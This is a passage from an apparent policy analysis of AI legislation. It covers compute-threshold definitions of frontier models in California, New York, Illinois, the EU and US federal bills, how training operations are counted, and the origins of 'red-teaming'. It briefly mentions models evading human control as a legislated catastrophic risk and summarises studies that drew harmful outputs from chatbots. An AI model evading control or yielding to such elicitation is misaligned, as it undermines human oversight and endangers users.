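After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bommasani was one of the lead writers of their final report, published in June 2025. The group considered training compute the most attractive of the measures based on development cost, but thought it usually worked best combined with other measures. It was wary of thresholds based on the developer's size alone. It also advised lawmakers to provide a way to change the thresholds, including the measure they use.

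The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) had pressed the last point in its comments on the draft report. It said a threshold could turn out to be too low, because large models might prove manageable, too high, because better algorithms and other techniques might make models below it dangerous, or both at once. LawAI warned that updating mechanisms would probably be left out unless someone advocated for them.

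SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* sets out the law's definitions, which begin with that of a foundation model. Such a model must be "trained on a broad data set", which is close to the Stanford wording. It must also be "designed for generality of output", so a very large model built only to forecast the weather would fall outside the law. The third requirement is that it be "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

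The last two phrases nearly match the definition of a foundation model in the European Parliament's negotiating position on the AI Act, adopted in June 2023. Both texts use "distinctive" where "distinct" would be more natural. The final AI Act replaced the term with "general-purpose AI model". California's drafters probably took the wording from the Parliament's position or from something that quoted it. If so, three American states have enacted a definition that the EU abandoned.

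A frontier model under SB 53 is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later modifications such as fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, and a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also have annual revenue above $500 million. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's cost test and added the revenue test and a requirement that the model be general-purpose.

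The definition of "catastrophic risk" describes the dangers and requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The causes it lists resemble the executive order's examples: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human involvement, and a model evading control.

### New York and Illinois adopt California's wording

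New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. The RAISE Act used the same computing threshold as SB 53. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, it also added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and covered distilled models. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and can transfer much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation.

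Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the basis of agreed amendments, which took effect in March 2026. The amendments replaced the cost floor and the distillation clause with California's definition. Gluck finds that the two laws have the same scope, except that New York's covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state and exempts academic research at accredited universities.

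The amendments simplified compliance for companies operating in both states, but they also removed a provision that addressed a weakness of the compute test. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and another company distils it into a smaller model using 10^25. The smaller model could have counted as a frontier model under the original RAISE Act if it cost enough. It almost certainly does not under the amended act, because the count includes only the operations used to train the smaller model, not those used to train the larger one.

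Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the legislature in spring 2026 and became law later that year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it has largely the same definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Its duties are more original. Large developers must undergo independent audits, and companies must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, as in New York, rather than the 15 days California allows.

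### Two federal texts in two months

By June 2026 the state wording had support in the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's blueprint for writing the three states' laws into federal law and then barring states from regulating the matter. In the same week Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It repeated the three requirements for a foundation model and the 10^26 threshold, and would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years.

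On 23 July the same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which took over the draft's provisions on frontier models. They changed the surrounding terms but kept the number and the definition of a foundation model, except for a clause tying the model to interstate or foreign commerce, the usual basis for federal power.

The June draft defined "artificial intelligence" by four of the five descriptions in the 2018 defence definition, leaving out the one about acting rationally. It also defined an "artificial intelligence model" as the set of parameter values, calculated from training data, that turns inputs into outputs. Seven weeks later, the July bill replaced both definitions with its reference to section 9401, which left "artificial intelligence model" undefined.

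The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act keeps a circular definition from the June draft. It includes any "substantial modification" of a model in the count of operations, but defines a substantial modification as a change in how a *frontier model* is deployed, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights. Whether a model is a frontier model therefore depends partly on a term that already assumes one, and many of the changes that term describes use no training compute. Courts could probably work out what Congress meant, since the bill also lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

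The larger change concerned money:

| Text | Any frontier developer | "Large" developer | "Very large" developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | no minimum | annual revenue above $500 million | no such tier |
| Great American AI Act draft | annual revenue above $50 million | annual revenue above $500 million | no such tier |
| FRONTIER Act | no minimum | over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |

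A revenue test protects small companies, but it also exempts a laboratory with rich investors and no product. The online essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded such a company. Under the June draft, a laboratory with no revenue would have had no duties, however much computation it used to train a model. According to the essay, the FRONTIER Act would fix this by requiring every developer that exceeds the compute threshold to publish transparency reports and disclose safety incidents.

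The fix is only partial because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending. A laboratory that spent $3 billion and earned nothing would still not be "large", so it would not have to publish a safety framework or commission the yearly audit. Once it earned more than $50 million over three years, it would have to do both, even though its models might be no more dangerous than before. About five companies would fall into the top tier, according to the essay, and only they would need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures continuously.

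### Who may change the number

The texts differ on whether officials can change the threshold without new legislation. Executive Order 14110 left the threshold to the Commerce Department, and SB 1047 would have let a state agency raise or lower it. Neither is in force, and no later text gives an official express power to lower the threshold.

In July 2025, SB 53 would have allowed California's Attorney General to update its definition of a "large developer" by regulation, to keep up with technology and scientific evidence. The legislature removed that power before passing the bill in September. According to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), written for an Assembly committee that month, the Department of Technology may instead advise the legislature on redefining which companies the law covers. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, with new ones every year after that. They can address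 what the definition measures as well as the numerical threshold, as the expert group wanted, but they take effect only if the legislature passes a new law.

New York gives its Department of Financial Services power to make rules, which Gluck contrasts with California's reliance on recommendations. The department could use that power to settle questions such as how to count operations. But a general power to implement a statute would probably not let the department replace a number that the legislature wrote into the statute.

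The June draft in Congress combined yearly recommendations with an expiry date. The director of CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, would have had to propose updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer by 1 January 2028 and every year after that, and to consider whether companies could tell if the law applied to them. The transparency provisions would have lapsed three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, so Congress could not have kept the definition by doing nothing. If the draft had become law at the end of 2026, Congress would have received two sets of recommendations before the provisions lapsed. The drawback is that the duties would have disappeared along with the definition if Congress failed to act.

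The FRONTIER Act has no such expiry date for its transparency rules. It would instead give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, power to "increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation. The official would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the bill's rulemaking authority as narrow.

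### A threshold that can only rise

The bill's criteria do not fit the power it grants. The Under Secretary would have to set each threshold where it best separates the models and developers that present catastrophic risk from those that do not, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". These advances can justify opposite changes. Better hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because it makes 10^26 operations cheaper and more companies then exceed it, including some whose models have become unremarkable. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they produce the same capability from fewer operations.

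Suppose that a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations before it can give serious help with a biological weapon, and that better algorithms cut the requirement by two-thirds each year:

compute needed after t years = 2 × 10^26 / 3^t

The FRONTIER Act would cover the first such model. A year later, a developer could build an equally dangerous one with about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold. After three years, it would take about 7.4 × 10^24, less than a tenth of the threshold. The Under Secretary could leave the threshold where it is or raise it to, say, 10^27, which would exempt the original model too. Covering the newer models would take an act of Congress.

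An Under Secretary probably could not lower the thresholds, because the bill grants only a power to "increase" them and requires the regular reviews to consider whether "an increase is warranted". The official might argue that the duty to set the thresholds at the best level implies a power to lower them, but after *Loper Bright* a court would decide that question without deferring to the official.

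*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critical online post, notes the same one-way restriction and doubts that the Under Secretary's office would have enough staff or expertise. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, more than the post expects the new office to have. Even the power to both raise and lower the threshold would be of little use to an office that could not judge where dangerous capabilities begin.

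There is a reasonable case for the restriction. Leading developers have usually trained each generation of models with more computation than the last, so their newest models should stay above the threshold even if older capabilities come to require less computation. An official who could lower the threshold could impose duties on smaller companies that Congress had not chosen to regulate, and a company planning an investment could not be sure it would remain exempt.

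That defence works if the law is about the most advanced models, which is how the Frontier Model Forum used the word "frontier". It is much weaker if the law is about catastrophic risk, the purpose stated in the bill's own criteria, because a capability does not become safer when a newer model surpasses it. States might not be able to regulate the models the bill leaves out either. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk transparency, audits and incident reports in frontier AI. Courts would have to decide whether "frontier AI" in that provision includes models below the federal threshold.

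### Copied number or common rule

Critics say that a number from a temporary reporting rule passed into one law after another, although no legislature had established that danger begins there. The drafting supports the charge of copying, since the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" appears in the executive order, SB 1047, SB 53 and both federal texts, and New York replaced its own wording with California's. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article on the law firm Cravath's website, notes that AI companies have already trained sophisticated models with less compute than earlier ones, and doubts that definitions based on operations can last.

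The same article accepts that a law covering only some models needs clear criteria, and that need is the best argument for the number. Measured against Schuett's list, a count of operations does well on ease of use and available information. A company must know that it has to test a model for dangerous capabilities before it has the results, so making the duty depend on those results would be circular.

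Supporters also want the rule to be uniform and to cover few companies. Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road", and the bill's co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, said it focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revenue and spending tests do more than the compute threshold to keep that group small. The Center for Data Innovation warns that a definition could be so broad that it burdens relatively harmless models or so narrow that it misses dangerous ones.

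Using compute to decide who must test is defensible. Dropping the provisions that would have corrected for its known errors was a poorer choice. These were SB 1047's benchmark test, New York's distillation clause and the power to raise or lower the threshold. The benchmark test was hard to apply, but the other two were workable. Replacing them with uniform wording made the threshold easier to comply with, but it also made correction harder because any state that now revises its definition gives up some of the uniformity that companies value.

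Congress has not yet enacted its own definition. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and it listed no further action as of early September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), in *Lawfare*, expects that the new Congress, with Democrats controlling both chambers, could produce a federal standard. Reintroducing the bill would give its sponsors a chance to correct the definition of an AI model and reconsider the one-way threshold before either became law.

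## Compute thresholds of 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 operations

Like the American laws, the EU's AI Act sets a threshold for training compute, but at 10^25 operations, a tenth of theirs. Executive Order 14110 and the European Commission have also each used a threshold of 10^23, for different purposes. A company can apply these thresholds only if it can work out how many operations a training run will take, preferably before the run begins.

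### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. For each parameter and each token, the prediction takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) and the adjustment about four more. This gives the usual approximation:

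C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Tokens repeated during training count each time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained with 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, for a total of about 10 trillion.

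Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The model is therefore well above the EU threshold and well below the American one.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, needs more care. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and only those active parameters add to the work. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

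6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is below both thresholds. Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, but they give the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

A company can also estimate compute from its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One image model in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations a second, at an assumed 50 per cent of peak, which comes to about 10^23 operations. The European Commission accepts any method that the company believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. A company could thus honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that took almost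 1.2 × 10^25.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula 6 × P × D covers ordinary training on a fixed body of text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well, and the formula omits the operations used to generate those answers. It also omits the work of relating tokens to one another across very long documents, though this is usually a small part of the total in a large model. An operation count also doesn't reflect the quality of the data or of the training method, which can make one model far better than another with the same count.

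For the 10^25 threshold, the AI Act counts "cumulative" compute. Under the Commission's rules, a company must include the operations it used to generate private synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model. If it generated 100 samples and kept ten, all 100 count. The company may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any parent model from which it distilled the new one.

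One odd result of these rules is that making synthetic training data public can put a model below the EU threshold. Suppose a company uses a large model with 400 billion active parameters to generate 15 trillion tokens of text, then trains a small model with 30 billion parameters on them. Training the small model takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations. Generating the text takes two operations per active parameter for each token, or 1.2 × 10^25 in total, so the combined figure is above the EU threshold of 10^25. If the company made the text publicly accessible, it could leave out the operations used to generate it, because the guidelines exempt public synthetic data, and the small model would fall below the threshold.

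### Where the numbers came from

| Threshold | Text | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | whether developers had to report a model trained mainly on biological sequences |
| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines, 2025 | whether a model is probably a general-purpose AI model |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, 2024 | whether the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
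| 10^26 | Executive Order 14110, then state laws | whether developers had to report a model; later, whether it is a frontier model |
| 10^26 | South Korean decree, 2026 | whether a system can come under extra safety duties |

In an appendix to their paper defining frontier models by their danger, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that regulators could treat any foundation model above some amount of compute as potentially dangerous, and gave 10^26 FLOP as an example. Executive Order 14110 used the same number three months later without explaining it. It is plausible but unproven that the number came from the paper.

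When President Biden signed the order, its general threshold of 10^26 operations was just above the compute used to train the largest models, and it applied to no known model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023 and released in February 2024. The Commerce Department kept the 10^26 threshold in its proposed reporting rule of September 2024. In January 2025 the department used it again in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Trump administration abandoned that May.

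The order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences and are much smaller than language models. Epoch AI's researchers reported in early 2024 that the leading model, a Chinese protein model called xTrimoPGLM-100B, had already exceeded this threshold, using about 6 × 10^23 operations.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations came out of the closed negotiations that ended in December 2023. Neither the Commission's 2021 proposal nor the European Parliament's position of June 2023 had contained a compute threshold, and the published texts don't identify who suggested the number. The Commission said at the time that the threshold would capture GPT-4 and probably Gemini, which were then the most advanced models. Two other models were close to the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Google's PaLM 2 was trained with about 7 × 10^24 operations,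 and the start-up Inflection AI had announced in November that it trained Inflection-2 with about 10^25.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties on AI systems above a compute threshold set by presidential decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as the American figure, but a system must also meet conditions on how advanced and how risky it is. The government can amend the decree without going back to the National Assembly.

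Only the Commission's 10^23 has a published derivation. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, a definition that is hard for a small company to check its model against. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission therefore estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size, and its estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. It had proposed 10^22 in its consultation, but raised the number after dropping examples that academic and non-profit groups had trained only for research.

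The eight examples also show that the indicator fits the recital only loosely. One model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below 10^23, while another with 600 million exceeds it because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The Commission treats 10^23 as a guide and allows exceptions in both directions. A model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations would meet both tests but still fall outside the category if it could do nothing else. The Stack cites an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models that had reached 10^23 when the guidelines came out.

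### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

The provider of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^23 operations, usually its developer, has duties on documentation and copyright. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities.

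The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies allocate compute in advance, the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts. The Commission relies largely on the provider's own figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter of November 2026 in which civil society groups and researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims.

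A provider may try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to present evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. It can't rely on its safety measures, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to manage. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the provider has to notify it again if the facts change substantially.

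The possibility of rebuttal matters more each year because the legal standard changes while the compute threshold stays fixed. Under the guidelines, "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations was at the frontier in 2023, but a new model trained with the same amount of compute may now be well behind it, which would give its provider a good argument for rebuttal.

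The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII to the Act that include the quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the experts took up their posts in June 2026, ten months after the duties began to apply. Until then, only the Commission could start the process. A provider must wait at least six months after designation to request a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

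### Companies that modify a model

Many European companies adapt other developers' models instead of training their own. The Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model, so the Commission set an indicative limit of one third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company that fine-tuned the model on another 100 billion tokens would use about 2.4 × 10^23, less than one per cent of the original compute. It would need about 5.2 trillion tokens to reach the limit.

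If a company modifying a model cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original, its limit is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. If a company exceeds the limit when modifying a model with systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as an exceptional case.

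The one-third limit leaves a gap for models trained with just under 10^25 operations. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but neither company automatically has the extra duties, because the first stayed below the threshold and the second added less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still designate the model, or decide that the modification had changed it enough to make the second company a provider.

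### More models above each line

In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10^26 operations. Extrapolating from current trends, Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counts only "notable" models, and warns that its projections increasingly understate the total once the largest models have passed a threshold, because developers document smaller models less well.

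The number of models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has grown faster. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses Epoch AI's data to project how new models will be distributed by training compute. It estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. By contrast, a relative threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year.

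Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advised raising the EU threshold to 10^26 in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, because 10^25 would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which a regulator could examine properly, and they recommended reviewing it twice a year. Their advice is not the official position of the Commission or the research centre.

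There is a good case for a higher threshold if the Act is about the most advanced models, as its wording suggests. But if the 2028 forecast is right, a fixed threshold of 10^26 would also cover far more than 20 models within a few years, so the change would only postpone the problem. The study also mentions a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, half the 10^26 that the study recommends for now.

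Changing the EU threshold is legally much easier than amending a statute. Article 51(3) lets the Commission raise or lower it by delegated act, and add benchmarks or other indicators. The FRONTIER Act allows only upward adjustments. Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, either the European Parliament or the Council of member states can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

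However, the Commission has not used this power. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that it would brief member states that September and that France and Germany wanted a higher number to relieve their own companies. Epoch AI puts Mistral Large 2, a French model of 2024, at about 2 × 10^25, so a higher threshold would clearly benefit its developer, Mistral. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note of February 2026 apparently listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to revising the other criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts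 and governments had urged one.

No public record of a delegated act, or a draft of one, exists as of early December 2026. Because of the delay, companies with middling models have to notify the Commission and argue for release from the duties, and the Commission, which gained the power to fine providers only in August 2026, has to process their arguments. A new threshold would change who has duties just as enforcement begins, so some hesitation is understandable. The EU case suggests that an easy amending procedure does not by itself prevent lock-in.

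### Does compute track capability?

Training compute was largely a good guide to a model's capability when developers did most of their training in one long run on text. Erben and colleagues reproduce an Epoch AI analysis of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute predict text better. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to such data, let developers forecast the improvement before training. The link between compute and particular skills was always weaker. Compute predicts average performance across many tasks fairly well, but not performance on a single task, which is what matters for a law about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

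Algorithms have also become more efficient. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction halves about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^25 operations in December 2023 using about 4 × 10^23 operations three years later, far below the EU's 10^25 threshold.

Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, weakened the link further. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3 and released it in January 2025, with results close to those of OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of R1's training compute was used after the main run. Adding that to the 3.3 × 10^24 operations of DeepSeek-V3 gives about 4.1 × 10^24, less than half the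 EU threshold.

The Act counts only computation done before deployment, so it excludes the compute a reasoning model uses to answer questions. An answer of 100,000 tokens from a model with 37 billion active parameters takes about 7.4 × 10^15 operations. That is roughly two billionths of the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, but the long chain of steps can determine whether the model solves the problem. A user can therefore get more capability by paying for more steps, without changing the model's legal status.

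Distillation then transfers the ability to another model with little compute. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning examples generated by R1, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. Even the largest developers no longer always use more compute to train a newer model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier and weaker GPT-4.5.

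Epoch AI compared capability trends and found that progress sped up at about the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute to generate answers. One of its four measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers may not have trained their models for such conditions. Because several changes happened within the same few months, the comparison can't separate their effects.

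The newest evidence concerns pretraining, the main training run. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record that month in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. It calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. If better methods or data explain much of the change, a given number of operations now produces more capability than it did when legislators chose their thresholds. The record is weak evidence about the industry as a whole, because it covers only OpenAI's models, which the company tested on its own code. It is still a reason to doubt that the old relationship between compute and capability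 holds even for pretraining.

### A filter or a measure of risk

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, that governments had not justified their numbers, and that the thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. One example is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed less than a year later.

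That example counts more against model size than against compute as a measure of risk. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but its developer trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for the smaller model. By the formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and training Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23. A fivefold difference in a year is still large, and it runs counter to the assumption in law that more compute means more danger. Hooker did not reject thresholds altogether, but preferred ones that change with the distribution of models and form part of a wider index of risk.

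Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a more limited use in a 2024 paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accepted that compute is a crude proxy for risk and should not by itself determine what safety measures a company must take, but argued that it should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. A company can estimate compute before training, while benchmark results and user numbers become available only later. Outsiders can also check it, and its cost keeps small developers below the threshold.

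The evidence since 2024 has favoured Hooker. In the study he co-wrote for the Joint Research Centre, even Heim says that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, though he still considers compute the best measure available before deployment. Critics of compute have not found another measure that a company can calculate before it has a model to test. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal, published by the Joint Research Centre, to use a model's "reach", the number of people who use it, but nobody can measure that before release.

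The harm from the weak correlation depends on how the law treats models that the threshold misclassifies. In the EU, a provider can contest the classification of a model above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it. California's SB 53 has neither procedure, so the count of operations settles a model's classification regardless of test results.

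## "Red-teaming" and the law's references to NIST

Compute thresholds determine which companies must test their models, but a law also has to describe the test. American and European lawmakers have mostly called it "red-teaming" or "adversarial testing", and neither term has a settled meaning in AI. Colorado's 2024 AI act left the meaning to NIST, whose publications contain several inconsistent definitions.

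### From war games to prompts

Red-teaming began in the military. In Cold War exercises, some American officers played the Soviet, or "red", side to test plans against an opponent who wanted them to fail. Computer security specialists borrowed the idea and the name for authorised attempts to break into an organisation's systems.

NIST's online glossary defines *red team* in this security sense, as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation's defences. Under an older entry, *Red Team/Blue Team Approach*, the defenders typically have to hold out "over a significant period of time", in a realistic operational setting and under set rules.

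AI companies used the term "red-teaming" for a different activity. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to write questions that drew offensive replies from another. The same year, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowd workers to talk a chatbot into harmful answers, and published almost 39,000 of their attempts. Neither project had a defending team or involved breaking into a computer. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, more than 2,000 people took turns of about 50 minutes trying prompts on eight language models.

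By October 2023, "red-teaming" covered any programme that lets users find prompts that produce bad outputs, according to Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023). Ranjit Singh and colleagues at the research institute Data & Society trace the same history in *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) and write that the term has "taken on a life of its own" in industry, regulation and public events.

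### What the executive order defined

Section 3(d) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, "often" under controlled conditions and together with the system's developers. It added that dedicated red teams using adversarial methods "most often" do this testing, and that they look for flaws such as discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse.

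The definition qualifies its other elements with "often" or "most often", so it firmly requires only that the testing be structured and look for flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out that this definition is broader than the usual security one, since the flaws need not concern security and the testers need not attack anything. It also doesn't require a minimum length of testing or testers from outside the company.

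The order separately required companies developing the most capable models to give the government the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until that guidance existed, they had to hand over the results of "any" red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on real or virtual events, and self-replication. Companies that had done no such testing therefore had no results to report. In Defense One (2023), the AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus complained that companies would only have to share the results of internal testing, however bad the risks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned in the same article that the order relied on red-teaming standards that did not yet exist and would be hard to create.

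NIST had 270 days to write the guidelines, and it consulted widely. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) describes a workshop the university held in February 2024. On the last day allowed, 26 July 2024, NIST published a first draft on managing the misuse of AI models, AI 800-1, which NIST lists among its responses to the order's red-teaming instruction. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed in January 2025. It is voluntary, covers risk management as a whole, and encourages but does not require the use of outside evaluators. It also says that best practices for evaluating models "remain in flux".

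President Trump revoked the order that same month, but NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* still reproduces the first sentence of the order's definition word for word. The entry cites SP 800-218A, NIST's July 2024 guidance on secure software development for generative AI, as its source and does not mention the executive order.

### Definitions from other bodies

NIST's Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1, also appeared in July 2024 and calls AI red-teaming an "evolving practice". It describes exercises that look for harmful behaviour in a model and stress-test its safeguards. Members of the public, specialists or other AI models can take part. The profile advises further analysis of the results before managers act on them.

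The Frontier Model Forum defined red-teaming in October 2023, shortly before the executive order, as a structured process of probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. The UK AI Security Institute, in its 2024 account of how it evaluates models, uses the term more narrowly to mean that experts in a field, such as biology, spend time with a model to test what it can do and to break its safeguards. The international subcommittee SC 42 has been preparing a specification on red-teaming within its 42119 series on AI testing.

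Of these texts, NIST's definition of a *red team exercise* is the furthest from prompt testing. It comes from the agency's catalogue of security controls for federal systems and describes a simulated attempt, under realistic conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes.

| Text | Drafted by | What the testers look for | Independence from the developer | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
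| "Red team exercise" | NIST security staff | weaknesses in an organisation and its systems | not specified | a "comprehensive assessment" of security |
| Executive Order 14110 | White House | flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system | none required | results to the government, under a separate section |
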